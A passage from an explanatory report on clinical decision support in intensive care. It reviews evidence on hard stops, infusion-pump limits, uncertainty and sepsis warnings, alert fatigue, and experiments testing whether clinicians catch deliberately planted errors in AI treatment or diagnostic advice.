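Rieder and colleagues measured how explainable the trees were by their size. Smaller trees are probably easier to follow, but the researchers did not test them with users and leave a user study to future work. The trees also depend on people supplying useful concepts, such as the distance to the nearest hole. For septic patients, clinicians would have to supply these, for example fluid per kilogram or net fluid balance. A short explanation could still be wrong about the patient, because it describes the shield's model of the patient.

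*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of safety on people. The software learns two values for every action, one for progress on the task and one for future risk. If the agent chooses an action whose risk is above a limit, a shield replaces it with one from a separate safety policy. The explanation is a graph of the agent's typical behaviour. It shows both values and, where a safety policy exists, whether each decision came from the task policy or the safety policy.

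The 270 participants were students at an American university and people recruited online. They watched an agent try to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. One group saw the task and risk values alone, another the graph without them, and another the full version. Participants then had to say what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table gives the share of correct answers:

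| Explanation | Agents without safety protection | Agents with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risk values | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with both values | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the values to the graph made no difference for unprotected agents and little for protected ones. The main text reports no significance tests, and the 73.7% doesn't match the paper's breakdown by type of protection, which averages 64.5%. When participants had to pick the safer of two agents, the full graph was not clearly better than the plain one. For one type of protection, only 40% of those who saw the values alone picked the safer agent, below the 50% expected from guessing.

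These results give little support for putting a bare risk number beside D. They are also only indirect evidence about clinical use, because the participants were lay people and none had to decide whether a shield had blocked the right action.

### Hard stops in hospital software

The best evidence on blocks in real care comes from older ordering software with rules written by people. Brian Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. Their rule concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that greatly increases the risk of bleeding when taken with warfarin.

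In one group, the software blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine, the university health system where Strom worked, calls this a "nearly hard stop". The other group had the usual system, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians dropped the order (did not place it again within ten minutes) after 57.2% of alerts with the block and 13.5% without it.

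The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. Four patients in the blocked group had been treated too late, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

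The 57.2% measures how often clinicians gave up the order, and the trial counted this as a success even if the patient needed the combination. Strom called the interaction between the two drugs one of the very few "that have been shown to matter", yet about 300 patients a year at his hospitals received both, sometimes for good reason. The evidence for a fluid limit in septic shock is much weaker, since the sepsis guideline accepts both liberal and restrictive approaches. Such a limit would probably need exceptions more often.

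A later review, by Powers and colleagues, is more favourable to hard stops. They concluded that hard stops have an important role but that researchers still need to work out how best to use them, according to the trade publication TechTarget. They also called for careful checks for harm and for users to take part in the design. Research on prescribing alerts in general is of poor quality. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only two of 13 randomised trials had concealed which group the next participant would join, a basic protection against bias.

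### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps apply a rule more like the woman's fluid limit. A "smart" pump has a drug library with a dose range for each drug. A nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit, but not one beyond a hard limit.

*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,738 infusions at a hospital in Bogotá. The pumps recorded 5,589 hard-limit blocks in a year. For noradrenaline, the limit was 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the blocked attempts ranged from 0.9 to 280. The highest, at 350 times the limit, was surely a slip, but the lowest could have been a deliberate choice for a patient in extreme shock. The researchers credit the limits with preventing errors, but they counted the blocks without reviewing each case, so it is unknown how many stopped a dose that a patient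 needed.

Staff ran 34% of the infusions in a basic mode that doesn't identify the drug and so can't apply its limits. The study doesn't give a reason. In a study of newborns, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, the share was 11–16%, and staff explained that the library lacked many of the fluids they used. A rule that doesn't cover ordinary practice can therefore lead people to use a mode with no protection.

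Dose limits also miss many errors, because a dose can be within the limits and still be wrong for the patient. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey that found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs, and estimated that smart pumps on their own would have prevented only one of these errors. In a simulated ward, smart pumps did seem to reduce nurses' errors when all the limits were hard or when the pumps worked with bar codes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology*.

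### From hospital rules to AI shields

These studies show that a hard block changes what clinicians do, including when it shouldn't. This probably applies to an AI system whose shield also controls orders or a pump, but it applies less well to a system that only recommends. Strom's clinicians knew which drug they wanted and saw the software block it. The septic woman's doctor may never have considered a litre of fluid, so if the block were hidden, the doctor wouldn't know there was anything to object to. A doctor who does want to give the litre can still order it, because the system doesn't control orders.

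Neither the trial nor the pump studies compared showing blocked actions with hiding them, so they can't establish whether D's entry would improve her doctor's decision. The experiments with lay participants don't establish this either.

The way hospitals test dose limits should carry over more directly. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a test of the limits for a neonatal unit before anyone used them on a baby. Researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary patients, some correctly and some with mistakes such as a tenfold rate or two drugs' rates swapped. A hospital could test a fluid limit the same way by entering a litre twice, mistyping the patient's weight, and adding a heart failure diagnosis that a scan has since ruled out, then checking which treatments disappear.

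## Warnings and why clinicians override them

A *warning* is a message that leaves the decision open. The septic woman's doctor can read it, dismiss it and carry on, which a hard stop would not allow. Warnings on an inspection panel can be about:

- **The patient:** her risk of dying is high.
- **The proposed action:** option A would bring her exactly to the 24-hour fluid limit.
- **The system itself:** its latest lactate result is six hours old, few past patients resemble her, or its estimates are very uncertain.

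A doctor can check a warning about the patient or the treatment against her own knowledge. She usually can't check a warning of "high uncertainty" this way, so she needs to know what the software measured.

### Disagreement among five networks

One way to measure uncertainty is to train several versions of a system and see how far apart their answers are. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, used five neural networks, each of which estimates the action value of every treatment. The software then works in four steps:

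1. It averages the five values for each treatment and picks the treatment with the highest average.
2. For each treatment, it calculates the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the five values are spread, and divides it by the size of the average μ. The ratio is σ / (|μ| + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
3. It takes the largest ratio for any treatment and applies the function tanh, which keeps the result below 1.
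4. If the result is above 0.2, it asks an expert.

The tanh function barely changes small numbers, so the software asks when the standard deviation for at least one treatment is more than about a fifth of the average. Suppose the woman's system had five such networks:

| Candidate | Values from the five networks | Average | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 500 ml of fluid | 0.51, 0.53, 0.55, 0.57, 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
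| B: more noradrenaline | 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| C: no change | 0.31, 0.39, 0.47, 0.55, 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The largest ratio is 0.27, which tanh reduces to 0.26, so the software requests an expert's input. But the networks' estimates differ mainly for C, and the system recommends B. If the panel printed "high uncertainty" beside B, the doctor would probably think the warning was about B. The panel should name the treatment that the uncertainty mainly concerns.

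The ratio also depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. If they gave every patient one extra point, the ranking and the spread would stay the same, but C's ratio would fall to 0.09 and the warning would disappear. Agreement among the networks doesn't prove that they are right. If all five learned from records in which the sickest patients received fluid early, all five may undervalue early fluid.

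Qin and colleagues tested their system on simulated patients with a simulated expert. The system referred 13% of steps to the expert, compared with 14% to 21% for four other methods. In an intensive-care unit with 20 patients and a decision every four hours, that rate would mean about 16 referrals a day. All the methods had a perfect safety score, but the score only measures whether the recommended treatment passed fixed rules about vital signs and contraindications, not whether the software referred cases where its advice was wrong.

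During the test, Qin and colleagues switched to patients about 22 years older, which was a useful check on how the software handles unfamiliar input. However, they report how often the software asked the expert only for the whole run, so it is unclear whether it asked more often after the switch. The software also holds uncertain cases until it has enough to send the expert a varied batch. This is a sensible way to gather training data, but the expert's answer may come too late for the patient whose case raised the question. The interface shows confidence bands around predictions, but the researchers have not yet tested these bands with clinicians.

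### Why most warnings are false

Even a fairly accurate warning is usually wrong if the problem it detects is rare. Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are unsafe, and a warning appears for 80% of the unsafe ones (its *sensitivity*) and stays off for 90% of the safe ones (its *specificity*). Among 1,000 recommendations, 20 are unsafe, and the warning appears for 16 of them. It also appears for 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only 16 of the 114 warnings, or 14%, are correct.

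Developers can change this by moving the threshold at which the warning appears. These invented figures show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Sensitivity, specificity | Unsafe recommendations missed | False alarms | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95%, 75% | 1 | 245 | 7% |
| Medium | 80%, 90% | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| High | 60%, 97% | 8 | 29 | 29% |

If checking a warning takes a minute, reviewers using the medium threshold spend about seven minutes for each unsafe recommendation they catch. That seems worthwhile if they check every warning. But the high threshold flags 12 unsafe recommendations with 41 warnings. If reviewers read all of those, but fewer than three quarters of the 114 warnings at the medium threshold, they will catch more unsafe recommendations with the high threshold.

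Hospital data show a similar pattern. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied a sepsis warning built into Epic's patient record software. The warning ran silently during 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. It had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 88%. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, or about one for every six false alarms.

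That count treats each hospital stay as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues tested the scores hour by hour as predictions of sepsis in the next eight hours, they found 24 false alarms for every correct one. The same threshold also performed very differently by age. It wrongly flagged 32% of stays without sepsis among patients over 69, such as the woman in the running example, but under 1% among those younger than 34. It also caught more of the sepsis cases in the older group, 67% compared with 35% in the younger.

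### What an override means

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing too many unhelpful ones. Researchers know it best from prescribing software, where clinicians override most alerts. The 2025 review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%.

Clinicians can have a high override rate without making mistakes. The same review describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, so a doctor who overrode nine out of ten could have been right nearly every time. The centre replaced the system with a more selective version, which produced 75% fewer alerts and which clinicians accepted more readily. Evaluating the change would also require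 knowing how many important alerts it removed.

But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can also make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm. The override rate alone cannot show whether clinicians dismissed alerts out of habit or because the alerts were wrong, and these problems need different remedies.

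An override can also mean that the doctor agrees with the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. The most common reason, at 33%, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Picking a reason from a menu does not prove that the doctor followed through, but counting all these overrides as rejections would be misleading.

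Clinicians sometimes override a warning because they want more information before acting. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, most often because they planned to measure the pressure again. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that another doctor was responsible for the decision.

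Alerts can also appear at the wrong moment, a problem that rewording the message would not fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home, but it appears if they open the form before the pharmacist has finished with it.

Clinicians seem more willing to follow an alert that uses specific facts about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before, and the published counts imply a rate of about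 4% for the other patients.

Presumably, doctors saw less reason to worry about a drug the patient had already taken. The alert might be more useful if it accounted for earlier prescriptions. But the study did not compare the alert with a less specific version, and the lower override rate could also reflect the drugs or the doctors involved. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts, compared with 52% in family and internal medicine.

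### TREWS and the Epic model

Sepsis warnings are closer to the woman's case, although they predict an illness rather than judge a treatment recommendation. One of the best-studied systems is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed its use at five hospitals over two years. When TREWS flags a patient, clinicians can open its analysis and record whether they think the patient has sepsis.

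TREWS flagged 82% of the 9,805 patients the researchers later identified as having sepsis. About a quarter of the patients it flagged were in this group. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of alerts, and on 73% within three hours. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

These counts also give a rough measure of how well clinicians separated correct alerts from false ones. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients in the sepsis group and about 25% for everyone else. They were clearly not responding automatically, but they still failed to confirm nearly three in ten of the correct alerts they evaluated. The researchers identified sepsis from the records afterwards, so some of these apparent mistakes may have been good judgements.

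Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms or was severely ill overall, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. Warnings could be most useful for patients without typical symptoms. Clinicians were also less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if they had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

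Henry and colleagues think the high response may be explained by few false alarms, a good fit with clinicians' routine and information about each alert. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that an adviser to the American Medical Association also credits the display of what triggered the alert. This would support inspection panels, but the study did not compare TREWS with and without that display. The developers had also changed TREWS in other ways in response to clinicians. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the deployed version waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. Waiting probably reduced false alarms, but it also gave clinicians less advance notice.

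Patients with sepsis received their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if clinicians dismissed or did not evaluate it. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports a later study that found patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts.

Neither result shows how much of the difference TREWS caused. A doctor who already suspects sepsis is likely both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics quickly. A doctor who dismisses it may believe the patient has another illness, and so order antibiotics later or not at all. Researchers can adjust for age and test results, but a doctor's suspicion is much harder to measure. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) calls the outcome study a trial, but nobody assigned patients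 or hospitals at random.

A randomised trial of a different sepsis alert in Thailand gives firmer evidence, at least about the speed of treatment. The systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving when the alert was used, compared with about 60% under usual care. Only three of the review's 11 studies looked at what happened to patients after a hospital introduced an alert.

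Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic model. The first version had a sensitivity of 33% in earlier research on hospital patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Mirugwe reports that one measure of its accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which means the model had partly been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. Mirugwe also says that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. That figure is second-hand, and acknowledging an alert is different from recording a judgement in TREWS.

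The second version is better but still produces many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The study did not measure whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

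Many hospitals mute repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour pause after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the model's ability to distinguish patients about to develop sepsis from the rest fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They think that early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Hospitals that mute alerts should probably let a new one through when the patient's condition changes substantially.

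TREWS has the better record so far, but the two systems differ in their data, hospitals, alert design and support for staff, so we can't attribute the difference to any single feature. The FDA cleared a commercial version of TREWS in April 2026. It displays "Sepsis Risk High" with a summary of factors that may have contributed, and clinicians must not use the flag as their only basis for a decision (FDA, 2026). Cleveland Clinic had already introduced the company's sepsis software in thirteen hospitals (Cleveland Clinic, 2025).

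Innolitics, which republishes FDA device records, lists a sensitivity of 79.4% and a specificity of 89.5% for the cleared version. These are close to the figures in the worked example. If 2.1% of patients had sepsis, as in the study by Henry and colleagues, about 14% of the flags would be correct. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 74.2%, below the listed target of 80%.

### On the panel or in a log

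These studies suggest a rule for the septic woman's panel, though none of them tested it. The panel should show the reviewer a warning only if it could change this decision and the reviewer can act on it in time. The software should log everything else for the operator.

| Warning | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lactate result is six hours old | On the panel | The doctor can order a new test |
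| Few past patients resemble her | On the panel, beside the recommendation | The doctor can give the advice less weight |
| The networks disagree about whether A or B is better | On the panel, beside the two values | It bears directly on the choice |
| The networks disagree only about how bad C is | In the log | C would not be the best option either way |
| Her risk of sepsis is high | In the log | The doctor is already treating her for septic shock |
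| Uncertainty warnings have doubled since a software update | In the log, with an alert to the operator | One patient's doctor can't investigate it |

The panel can show a warning without interrupting the doctor. Only one in seven warnings is correct, so a pop-up that she had to close each time would soon annoy her, whereas a line beside the relevant value takes a second to read. Interrupting her makes more sense when the possible harm is serious and immediate and the warning is usually right.

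The log should also include the uncertainty scores that fell below the threshold. In the worked example, four unsafe recommendations produced no warning. If the software saves only the warnings it displayed, the operator can count false alarms but has no scores from the missed cases to help decide whether to lower the threshold.

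## Whether a panel helps clinicians reject bad recommendations

Suppose the septic woman's heart failure is missing from her record. The fluid limit for heart failure then doesn't apply to her, the system underestimates the harm that fluid could do, and it recommends D, a litre. Her doctor knows about the heart failure from talking to the family. The doctor may spot the mistake without help, or may accept the advice in a busy moment. For the panel to make the difference, five conditions have to hold:

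1. The panel reflects what drove the recommendation. A short bar for treatment harm is informative only if the system used that estimate to rank D first.
2. The doctor looks at the panel.
3. The doctor understands it, and sees that the harm bar is too short for a patient with a weak heart.
4. The decision changes in the right direction. D's high predicted survival could reassure the doctor instead.
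5. The doctor has time to do all this before a nurse starts the infusion.

If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 33% of the time. The panel also helps only with mistakes the doctor would otherwise have missed. If doctors stop 83% of unsafe advice without a panel, helping them catch a third of the rest would raise that figure by less than six percentage points.

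Researchers at Imperial College London, including the lead developer of the AI Clinician, ran three studies relevant to these conditions. The studies used several kinds of explanation, but no reward breakdowns or lists of blocked actions.

### Doses with and without reasons

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients from real records. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw different versions of the same patient's case, so the researchers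 could measure how much each addition changed the prescriptions.

| Added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml an hour | 0.04 | 83 seconds |
| AI doses | 90 ml an hour | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| AI doses and explanation | 85 ml an hour | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

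The shifts were statistically significant for both AI versions but not for other doctors' doses. The AI's doses therefore influenced the doctors, and the explanation did not increase that influence.

The explanation was weak. Like the chart in the 2023 think-aloud study, it listed five measurements behind the patient's grouping, not the reasons for the dose. Several doctors commented that these measurements made no physiological sense as reasons. The study was therefore a fair test of a common kind of explanation, but not of one that shows how the system compared two treatments.

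The experiment also measured how much the AI's advice influenced doctors, but not whether their decisions improved. A doctor who moved 90 ml an hour towards the AI's advice may have improved the treatment or made it worse. An explanation that helped doctors reject bad advice and accept good advice could leave the average shift unchanged.

Doctors took no longer when they had an explanation to read. Either they read it in a few seconds or they ignored it, and the timings don't show which.

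### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether physicians would reject unsafe AI advice. They put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. The AI's advice was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. The first patient always came with safe advice, to build some trust in the system.

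The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The physicians chose doses for the next hour, then saw the AI's doses with four explanations and could revise their own. They then said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

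The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. The researchers assumed a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice. The rise from 83% to 92% was not statistically significant (p = 0.0823).

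The summary also compares this 92% with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% leaves out requests for help. Physicians asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so they stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of the safe advice, depending on how often they did both. Escalation may well be worthwhile, but it also takes up a senior doctor's time on sound recommendations.

Physicians who stop a recommendation can still be influenced by it. After unsafe advice, they changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A change of 0.08 is meaningful, since Option B would raise the septic woman's noradrenaline by 0.10. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

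Colleagues can also influence the decision. For one unsafe recommendation per physician, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had intended to stop the recommendation then agreed to let it go ahead.

### Why both rates matter

Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing both how often reviewers reject bad advice and how often they reject good advice. The first rate is not enough by itself, because a doctor who rejects everything stops all the unsafe advice but gets no benefit from the system. Overall accuracy is no better. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, a doctor who accepts everything is right 98% of the time and catches none of the unsafe ones.

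Psychologists combine the two in a number called d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart. They call this *sensitivity*, though it is not the same measure as a warning's sensitivity. The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of unsafe advice that reviewers stop, F is the share of safe advice they stop, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. A reviewer who stops safe and unsafe advice equally often has a d′ of 0. For the physicians in the simulation,

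d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) = 0.95 − (−0.55) ≈ 1.5

The other rows in this table are invented, to show what different panels might do:

| Reviewers | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in the simulation | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Equally good judgement, less suspicious | 59% | 10% | 1.5 |
| More suspicious, slightly worse judgement | 90% | 45% | 1.4 |
| Better judgement | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |

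In a study that reported only responses to unsafe advice, the last two panels would look equally successful, although one of them mainly made reviewers distrust the system. A hospital might still prefer suspicious reviewers if unsafe advice could kill and rejecting safe advice did little harm. That choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which d′ does not measure.

If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, reviewers at the simulation's rates would stop 17 of them, along with 284 of the 980 safe ones. Those 284 rejections wouldn't all be mistakes, since a "safe" recommendation in this experiment wasn't necessarily the best one. But an operator would still have many overrides to sort through.

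The estimate of 1.5 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1.9 if every decision is treated as independent. The advice was unusually easy to judge because the unsafe doses were extreme. Doctors would probably find a more ordinary suggestion, such as a litre of fluid for a woman with low blood pressure, harder to recognise as a mistake.

The main limitation is that every physician saw the explanations. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the 83%, if any, was due to them. Detecting an increase from 83% to 89% would require more than 500 unsafe recommendations in each of two groups, and this experiment had only 76.

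### What the physicians looked at

The physicians also wore glasses that tracked their eyes. The glasses worked well enough for 19 of the 38, whose data appear in a separate paper by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. The four explanations were in the corners of a large screen beside the bed:

- a description in words of how much higher the recommended dose's action value was than those of the alternatives;
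- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death after a change in dose;
- the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation;
- the three past patients who had most influenced the system's training.

The first of these is the closest to a list of candidate actions with their values. Physicians gave it about as much attention as they gave the others.

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, making an average of 962 fixations on it (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), compared with 704 when the advice was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase of that size. Festor and colleagues also found no significant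 increase in how often physicians looked back at the chart, the monitor or the patient, where they might have checked why the dose was wrong.

One possible reason is that an experienced physician can reject a wildly excessive dose on sight. Explanations might matter more for advice that looks plausible, which this experiment didn't include.

A bigger problem is that the explanations for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this to keep the experiment simple, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. Because the panel gave identical reasons for two very different doses, it could not reflect what drove the recommendation. Even a physician who read every word would have found little to distinguish good advice from bad. The study is useful evidence about attention, but it can't show whether an accurate explanation would help.

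Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which advice influenced people more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. The participants may have taken the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice was sound. If doctors did the same, an inspection panel could increase automation bias.

### Errors planted in treatment advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) deliberately included bad recommendations to test whether clinicians would catch them. The study's 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. The display, which resembled a list of candidate actions, showed one recommended drug and the top five drugs. Each of the five had two scores, the chance that the patient would stay on it for at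 least three months and the risk that they would drop out.

In a third of the cases with advice, the researchers replaced the top drug with a poor choice and left the other four options as they were. A clinician who distrusted the first option could find reasonable alternatives below it. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and these ratings determined the clinicians' scores. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice.

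| Explanation with the advice | Average score, correct advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb from specialists | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Overall, wrong advice reduced the score significantly, to 0.299, while correct advice made no significant difference. Clinicians would have scored 1 with correct advice if they had always followed it, so they must have ignored much of it.

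Of the explanations given with wrong advice, only the one based on the patient's history left clinicians scoring significantly lower than they did unaided. Their score was not significantly different from the score for wrong advice with no explanation, so the experiment shows that this explanation failed to protect clinicians, but not that it made the wrong advice more persuasive. Clinicians given wrong advice scored best when it came with rules of thumb, perhaps because a doctor can compare a rule such as "choose a sedating drug for insomnia" with the patient's symptoms, but that difference could easily be chance.

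### Errors planted in diagnoses

Larger studies with planted errors have mostly concerned diagnosis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations based on medical images with clinicians who judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors.

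Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without AI predictions. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a normal model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm. This experiment had a group without explanations, which the Imperial simulation lacked, so it is much stronger evidence on whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice. However, its explanations concerned images, and a doctor may find a highlighted area of an X-ray harder to interpret than a bar for blood pressure.

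Experience helps clinicians reject bad recommendations, but not enough to make their review reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

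These radiologists were much worse at catching errors than the physicians in the sepsis simulation. Part of the reason is probably that an incorrect category for an ambiguous image is less obvious than a dangerous dose. The sepsis physicians may also have done better because they had already chosen their own doses when the advice appeared.

More recent trials used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

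Independent assessors scored the physicians' reasoning. The group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The first group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

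The physicians had an average of over 12 minutes per patient, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason they missed the errors. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also didn't include untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

### Explanations that improved accuracy

In some experiments, clinicians do better with explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes one such experiment, but the clinicians saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, any display that makes clinicians agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even one that encourages blind trust.

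*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative study, which included both right and wrong advice. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from text and images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

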